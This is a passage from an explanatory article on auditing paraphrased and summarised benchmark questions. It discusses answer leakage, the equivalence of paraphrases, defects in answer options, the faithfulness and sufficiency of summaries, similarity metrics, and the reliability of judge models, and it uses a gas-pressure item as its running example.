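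Some screens are too narrow to catch this. The leakage-removal prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) checks only for direct mentions of the answer, or part of it, in words or numbers. It would pass both the zinc sulfide question and "What does the pressure rise to?"

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a broader screen. To test whether models had memorised outcomes, they had a separate model paraphrase forecasting questions, with instructions to preserve the meaning and conceal the outcome. Automatic checks then compared each paraphrase's meaning with the original's and ensured that the paraphrases differed enough from one another. A final screen rejected any phrasing that indicated the direction of the answer. The equivalent rule for a multiple-choice item would reject wording, such as "rise to", that makes some options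 less plausible than in the original.

Screening for direction is worthwhile because a partial hint can improve a score nearly as much as the answer would. Zhang and Stadie show this for forecasts scored by squared error. Suppose a model without a leak would give a 40% chance to an event that did happen, for an error of 0.6² = 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, cuts the error to 0.3² = 0.09, and this reduction is 75% of what full knowledge would bring. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to certainty brings w(2 − w) of the full improvement. This formula does not apply to items marked simply right or wrong, for which Zhang and Stadie model the gain as proportional to w.

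### Comparing guesses before and after

Benchmark makers can also look for hints by having a model answer the original and reworded questions many times and comparing the answers. Suppose a model too weak to solve the gas problem guesses each of the four options 5 times in 20 attempts. When the question is reworded to "What does the pressure rise to?", it might choose 2 atm and 4 atm 10 times each. The new wording contains a hint, because the model now chooses the gold answer twice as often and no longer chooses two of the wrong answers.

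A rise in correct answers alone doesn't show that a rewrite gave the answer away. If a model's answer changes from 1 atm to 2 atm when the rewrite restores the word "rigid" to the stem, the rewrite has fixed the question. A person therefore has to check which answers disappeared and decide whether they were defensible under the original wording.

If a model already answers the original question correctly every time, comparing its answers to the original and reworded versions won't reveal a hint, because it can't improve. A weaker model has more room to improve but may not use a hint that a stronger one would. Answers also vary between attempts and between harmless rewordings, so the comparison needs a baseline, such as the variation across several rewordings that people have already checked for hints.

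## When is a reworded question still the same question?

A rewording without hints can still be unfit for a benchmark. A paraphrase asks the same question as the original in different words and keeps the same gold answer. An auditor can split this definition into five tests. The gas item, in which a sealed rigid container at 300 K and 1 atm is heated to 600 K, shows how a rewording can fail each test.

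| Test | A rewording that fails it | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same gold answer | "It is heated by 600 K." | The answer becomes 3 atm |
| Same givens and constraints | "… at 200 K and 1 atm. It is heated to 400 K." | The answer is still 2 atm, but this is a new problem |
| Same thing asked | "By how much does the pressure rise?" | The answer becomes 1 atm, which is one of the distractors |
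| No new hint | "What does the pressure rise to?" | 0.5 atm and 1 atm drop out |
| Different wording | "A sealed rigid vessel holds …" | A model that memorised the original will probably recognise it |

The tests overlap, because changing the givens usually changes the answer too. But an auditor who checked only whether 2 atm was still the correct answer would accept the new temperatures, the hint and the one-word change.

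Swapping "container" for "vessel" changes too little, and the other rewordings change too much. How much the wording must change depends on the benchmark's purpose. A researcher who suspects memorisation needs wording the model won't recognise, while a single synonym may be enough for a study of how models react to synonyms. One rewording that passes all five tests is "An ideal gas fills a sealed vessel whose walls cannot move. It starts at 300 K and 1 atm and warms to 600 K. Find the final pressure."

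### Hard cases

Some rewordings pass or fail depending on what the benchmark is for. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le et al., 2026) lists several that a small model produced. The model changed "a decade" to "10 years", which is harmless in an arithmetic test but would spoil a children's vocabulary test. It also changed "triple digits" to "above 99", which has no upper limit. This makes no difference for a summer temperature, but if a question asks how many whole numbers have triple digits, the answer changes from 900 to infinitely many.

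In another question, someone had five pen pals and stopped writing to two. The rewording mentioned "the remaining 3", so the gold answer is the same but the model being tested no longer has to do the subtraction. Singh and colleagues call this "reasoning leakage".

Losing a negation reverses a question, but a rewording can also keep the negation and change the meaning of the words next to it. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) reworded MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. One question asks which option is "NOT a characteristic of bacteria". The new version asks which one "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms". A cell wall is a characteristic of most bacteria, but it is hardly a defining trait, because plants and fungi have cell walls too. If "they have cell walls" were an option, the new question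 would have a second defensible answer.

The model that Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested chose a true trait of bacteria in response to the new wording. They suggest that it relied on the word "NOT" and misunderstood the question without it. It may equally have chosen a trait that is true of bacteria but doesn't define them. They don't print the answer options, so a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

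Replacing a technical term with its definition is another borderline case. Suppose a rewriter changed "undergoes isochoric heating" in the gas item to "is heated at constant volume". The facts are the same, but answering no longer requires knowing what "isochoric" means. The change is harmless unless the benchmark tests physics vocabulary, in which case it is a hint. Cohen-Inger and colleagues avoided the problem by instructing the rewriter to keep all technical terms.

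### An audit of 400 paraphrases

Singh and colleagues studied whether models reason silently without being asked to. They compared a model's behaviour on a plain question with its behaviour when told to reason step by step and when told to give only the answer. One of their six measurements was how often the model gave the same answer to a reworded question as to the original. They used 50 questions each from GSM8K, a yes-or-no set, a single-step arithmetic set and a factual lookup set. Qwen3-4B Instruct reworded each question twice without seeing the gold answer, producing 400 paraphrases.

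The researchers compared the numbers in all 400 paraphrases with those in the originals. The numbers differed in 13 cases (3.25%), but the researchers judged the quantities equivalent in every case, such as "10 years" for "a decade". They concluded that changes of meaning were rare, though this conclusion rests mainly on the number comparison, because they don't report that anyone read all 400 texts for meaning.

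Six of the 400 paraphrases (1.5%) stopped mid-sentence. All six were among the 100 paraphrases of GSM8K questions, which are the longest, and the likely cause is a limit of 96 tokens (word fragments) on each rewording. A word problem usually ends with the actual question, so a truncated paraphrase may describe a situation without asking anything. The comparison of numbers apparently passed all six, since the 13 mismatches were all equivalent quantities.

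Other paraphrases changed too little. For 138 of the 200 questions, the rewriter produced the same rewording twice, so the second attempt added no information. This happened for 96% of the arithmetic questions, probably because there are few ways to reword "What is 8×6?".

For eight GSM8K questions, the rewordings were apparently exact copies of the original. The model answered without randomness, so it would always give a copy the same answer as the original. These eight questions therefore showed perfect consistency under all three kinds of instruction and could not help distinguish between the instructions.

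When Singh and colleagues left out the eight questions, their evidence for silent reasoning became slightly stronger. All four of their scores, from two models on two software set-ups, rose. One rose from 1.41 to about 1.54, and the others rose by 0.044 or less. They kept all 50 questions in the main results to avoid dropping any after seeing the results. They don't report the scores without the six cut-off texts, so the effect of leaving those out is unknown.

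### What automatic checks miss

Comparing the numbers in the original and reworded questions is an easy way to catch a rewriter that turns 300 K into 30 K. It misses any change made in words alone, such as "heated by 600 K" for "heated to 600 K", a dropped "not", or "By how much does the pressure rise?" for "What is the pressure?". It also raises false alarms over harmless changes, such as "10 years" for "a decade". It would probably flag "the remaining 3" as well, but a person would still have to notice that this rewording, unlike "10 years", does part of the calculation for the solver.

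Changing a number doesn't always change the answer either. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* edited one number in each of a set of word problems to try to make the original answer wrong, but a judge model found that about 10% of the edited problems still had the same answer. If the gas item mentioned a 5-litre container, for example, changing it to 8 litres wouldn't change the pressure.

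Another check is to have a capable model solve the reworded question and see whether it still reaches the gold answer. The same researchers also tested paraphrases of questions that their models had already solved without written reasoning. When their largest model was allowed to reason, it found the original answer at least once in ten attempts for 99% of the English paraphrases, so few of those paraphrases can have changed the answer. But requiring only one success in ten is a weak test. An ambiguous question could pass because the model sometimes picks the intended reading, and a question with a hint would pass even more easily.

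Many projects also measure similarity with a program such as Sentence-BERT, which turns each text into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the texts are about the same things in similar words. This score doesn't suit paraphrases well, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning and changes the wording. Changing "heated to 600 K" to "heated by 600 K" alters the meaning, but the score would be very high because only one short word is different. A thorough and accurate rewording could easily score lower.

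### How two large studies checked their rewordings

Lunardi and colleagues had a model write five paraphrases of each question and left the answer options unchanged. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models they tested scored lower on the paraphrases than on the originals, five scored about the same, and one scored higher. The lower scores may reflect changes in the questions' meaning rather than a weakness in the models, because two of the instructions given to the paraphrasing model could have caused such changes.

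One instruction was to avoid negations. A rewriter can turn "Which of these is not a mammal?" into "Which of these is the exception among mammals?", but it may also drop the negation and reverse the question. The other instruction was to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". This is risky for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the best continuation of a short text. The rewriter saw the text without the options. If a text broke off mid-sentence, the rewriter may have finished the sentence, leaving the options to continue a sentence that had already ended. HellaSwag supplied 75,050 of the paraphrases (28%).

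Lunardi and colleagues offer another argument for the quality of the paraphrases, besides the equal average accuracies described earlier. As they added more versions of a question, the models gave steadily more distinct answers to it, and the researchers suggest that an erratic pattern might have indicated changes of meaning. But adding a version can't reduce the number of distinct answers, because the earlier answers still count. Paraphrases that changed the meaning would therefore also have produced a steady increase.

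Cohen-Inger and colleagues checked their rewordings much more closely. DeepSeek 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku each reworded the MMLU questions, and another model reworded GPQA. The researchers computed similarity scores for all the texts and had a judge model compare each rewording with its original. The judge found errors of meaning or insufficient similarity in about 1–2% of the rewordings, which the researchers corrected. People also examined the texts that scored below 0.7 for similarity or failed the judge's check. This manual work covered about 20% of MMLU and 50% of GPQA.

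The judge's instructions are a useful checklist. A rewording fails if it reverses the logic, turns "if" into "if and only if", replaces a precise term with a vague one, swaps "weight" for "mass", or answers the question. Two questions are equivalent if an expert would give exactly the same answer to both, so "What does the pressure rise to?" is equivalent to the original because an expert would answer 2 atm either way. The instructions don't mention the answer options, and without them nobody can tell whether "defining trait" makes a second option correct.

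The human check targeted suspicious texts, which is a sensible way to find errors but doesn't show how many remain. Reviewers never saw about 80% of the MMLU rewordings, and the researchers don't report a defect rate for texts that passed the automatic checks.

Some of their examples suggest that such defects exist. They print six rewordings that a model got wrong after answering the original correctly. Two seem to be good paraphrases. One asks when the first Jaina temples were established instead of when they appeared, and the other changes "is not a reason why" to "does not explain why". The bacteria question is doubtful. A law question originally asked what verdict a defendant would most likely receive, and the new version asks for "the most probable outcome", which could include a plea bargain. The answer options may still make the intended meaning clear.

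A mathematics question changed more seriously. The original, as printed, divides 7 by the reciprocal of an integer y, which gives 7y, but the rewording divides 7 by y itself. Both versions set the result equal to 4, which is impossible for any integer y, so the printed original is probably not an exact copy of the benchmark's question. Dropping "reciprocal" would still change the calculation. The researchers chose these six questions to illustrate the models' mistakes, so the examples don't show how common faulty rewordings are.

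To decide whether a model had become too dependent on the original wording, Cohen-Inger and colleagues used McNemar's test. It compares the number of items that a model loses after the rewording (l) with the number that it gains (g):

> χ² = (l − g)² / (l + g)

For example, if a model misses 500 reworded questions that it answered correctly in their original form, and correctly answers 400 that it originally missed, the test statistic is 100²/900 ≈ 11.1. This is well above 3.84, the usual threshold for a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The test can rule out chance as the cause of the drop, but it can't rule out defective rewordings.

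Across 27 open models, accuracy was on average 2.15% lower on the Claude rewordings than on the original questions. The paper's summary gives 2.75%, which covers only the models whose drop was statistically significant. Both figures are relative to the original score. GPT-5-mini, tested separately, fell from 90.56% to 88.35%, a relative drop of 2.44%.

Defective rewordings could explain GPT-5-mini's whole 2.21-point drop if about 3.4% of the rewordings were defective and each left the model guessing among four options (2.21/(0.9056 − 0.25)). If each defective rewording always led to a wrong answer, 2.4% would be enough. The judge found fewer than that, and the researchers corrected the ones it found. The model is therefore probably somewhat sensitive to wording, unless the judge missed many defects.

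More accurate models tended to lose more points when questions were reworded. Cohen-Inger and colleagues take this as a sign that these models rely on familiar phrasing. But defective rewordings would produce the same pattern because, as with the shortened GPQA Diamond stems, a model can lose points only on questions it used to get right.

### When the answer options change

Neither study changed the answer options, which avoids other defects. Suppose the gas question's options are labelled A to D in increasing order, so the correct answer is C (2 atm).

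| Change to the options | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A distractor becomes true | "4 atm" becomes "more than 1 atm" | Two options are correct, but only one earns the point |
| The gold answer becomes false | "2 atm" becomes "an increase of 2 atm" | No option is correct |
| The order changes but the key doesn't | The options run from 4 atm down to 0.5 atm, and the key still says C | 1 atm earns the point |
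| The gold answer stands out | Only "2 atm" gets an added explanation | A model can choose it by its length |
| Options disappear | 0.5 atm and 4 atm are gone | The chance of a lucky guess rises from 25% to 50% |

A program can reliably keep the answer key correct by storing the gold answer as text and looking up its new letter after each shuffle. It can also count the options and compare their lengths. But a person has to check whether a distractor has become true, because that depends on the subject matter.

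Grammar can also give an answer away, because even a model that doesn't know the subject can easily dismiss an option that doesn't fit the stem. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the question asks where to put "this item" and one of the distractors is the plural "used styrofoam plates". A rewriter can create such a mismatch by changing only the stem, for instance by turning an unfinished sentence into a question but keeping the options that were written to complete the sentence.

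In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) deliberately reworded answer options. They calculate the probability a model assigns to the text of each option after the question and count the most probable option as its choice, so the model doesn't have to write an answer. A model can therefore lose a point because the correct answer is worded unusually. In their method, ParaEval, another model writes up to five alternative wordings of every option, and each option gets the score of its most probable version.

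To test ParaEval, the researchers trained English and Spanish models on the same documents, translated for the Spanish models. With ordinary scoring, the smallest English model scored 2.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart on the ARC-Easy science questions. With ParaEval, the difference fell to 0.28 points. If training gave the two models the same knowledge, as the researchers intended, most of the original difference came from wording.

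Their results also show that giving alternative wordings to only the correct answer can inflate a model's score. The small English model scored 33.3% on MMLU with the original options and 34.0% when every option had alternative wordings, but 62.5% when only the correct answer had them. The correct answer then had several wordings that could receive a high probability, while each distractor had only one. A pipeline that improves the wording of only the correct answer could produce a similar bias.

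Janeiro and colleagues automatically removed duplicate wordings and any new wording that matched one for a different option. They also checked whether short wordings revealed the answer, and found that always choosing the shortest would have scored about 25%, no better than guessing.

To check meaning, two annotators read 20 paraphrases in each language. They accepted all 20 in Spanish and 19 in English. The rejected paraphrase, for the question "Which two terms are used to describe weather?", changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The two options describe the same things, but the second no longer names two terms. An annotator who compared the options without reading the question would probably have accepted it. Twenty texts per language are too few to rule out a defect rate of several percent.

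An auditor might question some of the examples that Janeiro and colleagues print. In one, a question about identifying minerals, the correct option "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" became "Streak test". The model rated the original wording the least probable of the four options and the new wording the most probable. The researchers conclude that the model had the knowledge all along. But the two wordings test different things, since a student could know either the procedure or its name without knowing the other.

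In a genetics question, rewording changed the distractor "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" to "Genes can skip generations", and the model switched from the correct answer to this distractor. The original distractor is false, but the new one is close to the common saying that traits can skip a generation, which is true of some inherited traits. The model may have changed its answer partly because the new distractor was closer to the truth.

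Meaning can also change over two steps. One English distractor was "the change in the amount of motion". The Spanish translation used "cantidad de movimiento", which literally means "amount of motion" but is also the Spanish term for momentum. The rewriter then produced "variación del momento", a change in momentum. Each step is defensible by itself, but together they turned an everyday phrase into a technical one. The model didn't choose this option, so the change didn't affect the score.

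### Repairs that add new faults

People who repair a benchmark usually check whether they fixed the fault they targeted, but Balepur and colleagues also looked for new faults. They compared well-known benchmarks with revised versions of the same benchmarks, using judge models they built to apply 19 rules from education research on writing multiple-choice questions, such as having one correct answer and making every distractor plausible.

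MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU in which a language model wrote additional distractors. The average accuracy of ten models fell from 79% on MMLU to 63% on MMLU-Pro. The share of items that the judges flagged for having more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%, and the share flagged for implausible distractors from 7% to 17%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The gold answer is "zero", and one of the added distractors is "does not change". Part of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from models choosing a correct answer and getting no credit. ParaEval's automatic check for overlapping options would not catch this pair, because the two have no words in common.

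The higher rates may reflect the number of distractors rather than their quality. An MMLU item has three distractors and a typical MMLU-Pro item has nine, so there are three times as many chances for one of them to be correct. If each distractor carried the same independent risk as before, the share of items with more than one correct answer would rise from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9³), which is above the observed 22%. A benchmark maker who adds distractors must check each one more strictly to keep the same share of sound items.

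GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, had mixed results too. The share of items with more than one correct answer fell from 18% to 4%, and the share whose options differed noticeably in length fell from 52% to 43%. But grammatical mismatches between the stem and the options rose from 68% to 79%, perhaps because of the automatic filtering.

Balepur and colleagues also asked three models to repair questions from TruthfulQA, and told them which faults the judges had found. Before the repairs, 97% of the questions broke at least two rules. Afterwards, 64% to 68% still did, and 26% to 32% had no faults at all. However, 56% to 68% of the repaired questions had a new fault.

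These percentages are rough because the judges make mistakes. On the writing rules, the best single judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, while a judge that never reported a fault would have agreed 74% of the time. The researchers chose the best judge for each rule, which should help somewhat. A comparison between two versions of a benchmark is more trustworthy than either percentage alone, as long as the judges make similar mistakes on both. Anyone who reads the "zero" and "does not change" options together can see that both are correct, without relying on the judges.

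## When can a summary stand in for the original?

A summary, unlike a paraphrase, should leave something out, so an auditor has to judge whether the missing facts matter.

A summary is faithful if its source supports everything in it, and sufficient if it keeps everything needed to reach the gold answer. A faithful and sufficient summary can still leak by stating a conclusion that the test-taker should reach independently. These shortened versions of the gas item show that a summary can have some of these three properties without the others.

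| Summary | Faithful? | Sufficient? | Leaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ideal gas, sealed rigid container, 300 K, 1 atm, heated to 600 K. Pressure?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Ideal gas, sealed rigid container, 1 atm, heated to 600 K. Pressure?" | Yes | No | No |
| "Ideal gas, sealed rigid steel container, 300 K, 1 atm, heated to 600 K. Pressure?" | No | Yes | No |
| "Ideal gas, sealed rigid container, 1 atm, temperature doubles. Pressure?" | Yes | Yes | Partly |

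Leaving "300 K" out of the summary adds nothing false, but it makes the item unanswerable. The pressure must rise, but without the starting temperature nobody can choose between 2 atm and 4 atm. An auditor who checked only for false statements would accept this summary. The invented word "steel" is harmless in this item, though a rewriter that invents one detail may invent a worse one elsewhere. "Temperature doubles" is accurate and short, but it gives the solver half of the calculation.

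Whether a summary is sufficient also depends on the answer options. If they were 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 atm, a reader could still choose 2 atm from the summary without "300 K", because it is the only option higher than the starting pressure. An auditor therefore has to read the summary together with the options.

Whether a summary can stand in for the original depends on the question being asked. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, compared 12 ways of having OpenAI models summarise documents. One document was a guide to cutting vegetables into thin sticks, which recommends a length of 2–3 inches for cooking and allows longer pieces for eating raw. One method summarised the guide in chunks and then combined the results, and its summary gave 2–3 inches as the length for all sticks. Another method first extracted the most important sentences, and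 its summary left out the step of cutting the slices into sticks, along with their thickness. Anyone relying on the first summary would get a benchmark question about the length of raw sticks wrong, and the second summary doesn't contain the answer to a question about thickness.

### The GPQA Diamond experiment

In the GPQA Diamond experiment, when GPT-4o cut the 198 question stems to about half their length, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 75% to 64%, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed near 41%. The experimenter had tried a few prompts until the summaries looked satisfactory, although some were longer than the original. GPT-4o-mini answered the questions in five rounds and o3-mini in three. Both models are now old, so the experiment is a useful small example but not evidence about current models.

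The experimenter grouped the questions by how much GPT-4o had shortened them and found that, contrary to expectation, heavier cuts did not lower scores more. The drop for o3-mini was similar whether the cut was light or heavy, and GPT-4o-mini did about as well on questions reduced to a fifth of their length as on the originals.

Lost information could still have been the problem, because word count is a poor measure of it. The gas item becomes unanswerable without "300 K", while a long chemistry question might lose a paragraph of background without harm. The groups may also have differed in other ways. For example, the experimenter pointed out that difficult questions might have been harder to shorten.

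The experimenter also used BERTScore to measure how much meaning each summary kept. It pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other, taking context into account, and averages the similarities. The summaries averaged 0.90, and only two of the 198 scored below 0.80. The experimenter took this as a sign that the summaries largely preserved the original meaning.

But BERTScore also gave 0.79 to the greeting "hello world!" paired with a string of random symbols. If unrelated texts typically score 0.79, an average of 0.90 is only about halfway from there to a perfect score of 1 (0.11/0.21 ≈ 0.52). One pair can't establish the scale's lower end precisely, but it shows that 0.90 is a much less impressive score than it looks.

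Like the similarity scores for paraphrases, BERTScore would barely change if a summary lost one necessary word, such as "rigid". In the experiment, o3-mini did worst on the summaries that scored closest to the originals, between 0.95 and 1.00. Only 12 summaries scored in that range, so each question was worth about 8 percentage points and the result may be chance.

Yuan and Zhang found that a higher BERTScore can go with lower faithfulness. Across their 12 methods, BERTScore had a correlation of −0.685 with AlignScore, a trained model that estimates how well a source supports a text. They used BERTScore to compare the summaries with human-written ones, not with the source documents, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to GPQA Diamond. It is still a good reason not to treat BERTScore as a measure of faithfulness.

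### Lost information or disturbed memorisation?

Either could have caused o3-mini's drop. Memorisation could explain why light and heavy cuts led to similar drops, since any change of wording might disturb recall. The experimenter was not convinced, partly because it would mean that o3-mini had memorised questions and GPT-4o-mini had not.

Lost information explains the difference between the models more easily, because o3-mini had more correct answers to lose. Roughly 30 to 45 faulty summaries would account for its whole drop, depending on whether it always got those questions wrong or guessed among four options. But more of a high-scoring model's correct answers may also come from memory, so the difference between the models doesn't show which explanation is right. The summaries also often had odd formatting, which could have made symbols harder to read.

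Checking the summaries could help explain why o3-mini lost points. Someone who knows the subject could compare each summary with the original stem and options, without knowing how the models had answered, and mark whether it was sufficient to answer the question. This takes subject knowledge because a word like "rigid" would look unnecessary to anyone without it. If o3-mini lost points mainly on the insufficient summaries, lost information would be the likely cause. If it lost just as many on the sufficient ones, the change of wording must have mattered.

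Reading alone would not prove memorisation, since a model can be sensitive to wording without having seen a question before. The experimenter suggested a follow-up in which a model lightly rewords the questions without shortening them. If somebody also checked the rewordings, this would show how much a change of wording alone lowers performance.

### Human and model summaries

Models still summarise less faithfully than people do, according to a large comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026). Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, summarised Chinese novels, scientific papers, sets of news articles, recorded academic talks, and EU laws in 24 languages. People had already written a summary of each source.

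For 1,820 of the sources, raters saw the original and all six summaries in random order, without knowing that a person had written one of them. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked the six by overall quality. The researchers selected raters with a test that compared applicants' ratings with those of experts, and 167 of 787 applicants passed.

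The raters ranked the human summary above a model's summary in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of source. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than every model's on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human summaries on coherence. A summary that reads well is therefore not necessarily faithful, and an auditor who gives one overall mark may reward good prose.

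The published human summaries might have been in the models' training data, so Liu and colleagues also had 81 people write 120 new ones without AI tools. The new summaries beat the models' on informativeness and faithfulness by a wider margin than the published ones had, for all five types of source.

The gap may be smaller for benchmark questions, which are much shorter than novels or scientific papers. When judge models rated summaries of scientific papers, the human-written summaries scored higher on faithfulness by 0.26 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.57 points for the longest third. The gap may also have narrowed since the study, because OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models.

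In a separate automatic test by Liu and colleagues, how human summaries of scientific papers compared with the models' depended on what counted as unfaithful. The researchers split each summary into claims and looked for support only in the source. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human summaries scored about 0.06 above the models' average on four of the five types of source, but 0.05 below it on scientific papers. The people summarizing those papers had often added background for general readers that was true but did not appear in the paper. When the researchers also accepted evidence from the web, the human summaries again scored higher than the models'.

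Readers of science news benefit from background added to a summary, but a benchmark needs a stricter rule because even a true addition can make the question easier.

Human raters may not count true additions to a summary as faults unless told to. On a subset of 24 scientific papers, they rated the human summaries 0.37 points more faithful than the models' average, so they apparently did not penalize the background those summaries added. The instructions for a benchmark audit should state this rule.

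### Counting what a summary keeps and adds

*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) measures both sides of the problem without a human or model judge. It studies models whose reasoning goes wrong when it gets long. After every 4,096 tokens or so, a second model summarises the reasoning, and the first model continues from the summary and the last few lines of the reasoning.

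To compare a summary S with the reasoning H that it replaces, a program extracts a set of items, I(S) and I(H), from each text. An "item" here is a small piece of information, such as a number or the position of a box in a puzzle. Source-item recall is the share of the source's items that the summary keeps:

> Source-item recall = |I(H) ∩ I(S)| / |I(H)|

The bad-item rate is the share of the summary's items that are missing from the source or conflict with it:

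> Bad-item rate = |I_bad(S; H)| / |I(S)|

Suppose a chain of thought about the gas question contains four items: a starting temperature of 300 K, a final temperature of 600 K, a starting pressure of 1 atm, and a temperature ratio of 2. A summary reads, "The gas starts at 300 K and 2 atm and ends at 600 K." It keeps two of the four items, so its recall is 2/4 = 0.50. One of the summary's three items, the starting pressure, conflicts with the source, so its bad-item rate is 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

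The bad-item rate is a rough measure of faithfulness, and recall is a rougher measure of sufficiency. A good summary drops items the solver no longer needs, so its recall should be well below 1. Recall also weights every item equally, although losing the starting pressure does more damage than losing a ratio the solver can recompute. If the program extracts only numbers, neither measure changes when the summary leaves out the word "rigid".

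Cao and Xie compared summaries on 512 pieces of reasoning in each of five settings. In one of the two mathematics settings, an ordinary model's summaries had a recall of 0.22 and a bad-item rate of 0.295, meaning that nearly three in ten of their items lacked support in the source or contradicted it. Cutting the length limit from 512 tokens to 128 lowered the bad-item rate to 0.130, but it also lowered recall to 0.11, so the shorter summaries left out more of the reasoning. A benchmark maker who tracked only the bad-item rate would have considered the shorter summaries an improvement.

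Training rewarded a summary when the solving model would predict much the same next words after reading it as after reading the full reasoning. This raised recall to 0.27 and lowered the bad-item rate to 0.068. The reward needs no gold answer to test whether a summary is sufficient, but it can overlook a missing condition, such as "rigid", that the model fills in by itself.

### What a summary of reasoning must keep

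A summary of reasoning has to preserve how far the work has progressed as well as what it has found. Cao and Xie show this with a list of 64 multiplication problems. In one run, the first summary came in the middle of Problem 13. The untrained model's summary kept only the multiplication in progress. The solver finished it, treated it as the whole task and stopped, leaving 51 problems unattempted. The trained model's summary also recorded that Problems 1 to 12 were done, and the solver then got 63 of the 64 right.

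Their instructions to the summariser are a good starting point for a written rule. The summariser must copy every result that the solver still needs and briefly explain where it came from. It can drop false starts and repeated checks. It may not add anything or take the work further, and it is told "do not fix anything that looks wrong". A summariser that quietly corrects an error makes the reasoning look better than it was, which would spoil a benchmark that tests whether models notice errors in each other's work.

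These summaries go back to the model that wrote the reasoning, so there is no reason to remove an answer it has already found. A benchmark that passes reasoning to a different model may need to remove the answer from the summary, just as it would from a full chain of thought. A model told only to keep the important results will keep the answer, because it is the most important result.

Whoever writes the rule also has to decide what to do with abandoned attempts. Suppose a chain starts by assuming a movable piston and reaches 1 atm, then corrects this because of the word "rigid" in the question. Dropping the attempt saves space, but including it may help the receiving model avoid the same mistake. If the benchmark compares full reasoning with summaries, an auditor should record such losses even when the summary still leads to 2 atm.

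### Reasoning that is already a summary

Researchers who collect reasoning from the main commercial models usually get a summary instead of the original. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* explains that a different model writes the visible summary and that no setting returns the original chain of thought. The company cites preventing misuse as a reason. OpenAI also withholds the original reasoning and provides a summary on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, customers pay for the full thoughts that Gemini models generate but receive only summaries.

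For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study of how useful one model's reasoning is to another. A company's summariser may have removed steps that a weaker model needed, or made a confused argument look tidy. A low score could then reflect the summariser's changes rather than the original reasoning. If a benchmark maker shortens such a text again, the tested model receives reasoning that has been summarised twice.

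These summaries can also reveal the answer. In an example from OpenAI, the reasoning summary for a question about the capital of France names Paris in its first sentence. The example summary from Anthropic, for a question about a greatest common divisor, ends with the correct answer, 21. Neither company promises to withhold the answer, so benchmark makers have to remove it themselves.

OpenAI and Google report how many tokens of reasoning a model generated. An auditor can use this number to work out how much shorter the summary is, but not what it leaves out. The word counts for GPQA Diamond have the same limitation. Only the company can compare the summary with the original. Benchmark developers who must show that their reasoning summaries are faithful and sufficient therefore need models that reveal their full reasoning, such as the 12 open models that Roytburg and colleagues used.

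## Can another model do the checking?

People read slowly, so many projects that rewrite benchmark questions use a judge model to accept or reject the results. The judge usually receives the original text, the new text and a written rule. Faghih and colleagues, for instance, asked their judge whether a question and its paraphrase were interchangeable, and allowed it to answer only yes or no.

A judge can mistakenly reject a sound output, such as a rewording of the gas item that replaces "rigid container" with "vessel whose walls cannot move". It can also mistakenly accept a defective output, such as the summary that omits "rigid". The judge's sensitivity is the share of sound outputs it accepts, and its false-acceptance rate is the share of defective outputs it accepts.

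Suppose a rewriter produces 2,000 outputs, 5% of them defective, and the judge accepts 97% of the good outputs and 30% of the defective ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1,843 | 57 | 1,900 |
| Defective | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 1,873 | 127 | 2,000 |

The judge accepts 93.65% of the outputs, and about 1.6% of those are still defective (30/1,873), down from 5%. It also rejects 57 sound outputs, which may not be a random selection. A cautious judge will probably reject the most heavily reworded outputs most often, leaving those closer to the original wording. That is a drawback if the purpose is to test whether a model has memorised the original.

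### Why high agreement can mislead

Researchers often validate a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. The judge in the table is right about 1,913 of the 2,000 outputs, or 95.65%. A judge that accepted everything would be right 95% of the time and would never catch a defect.

In tests by Balepur and colleagues, GPT-5 beat this kind of baseline on benchmark questions but not on university exams, where faults were rarer. It agreed with 87% of the 4,123 human labels for the exam questions, but a checker that never reported a fault would have agreed with 93%. SAQUET, an older tool that combines fixed rules with GPT-5 and had been tuned on these exams, also agreed with 93%, but it did find faults.

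Cohen's kappa partly solves this problem by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On the exam questions, kappa was 0 for a checker that never reports a fault, 0.30 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for SAQUET. For the judge in the table, chance agreement is 89.3%, so kappa is about 0.59. Kappa combines the two kinds of mistake into one number, but a benchmark maker needs to know them separately.

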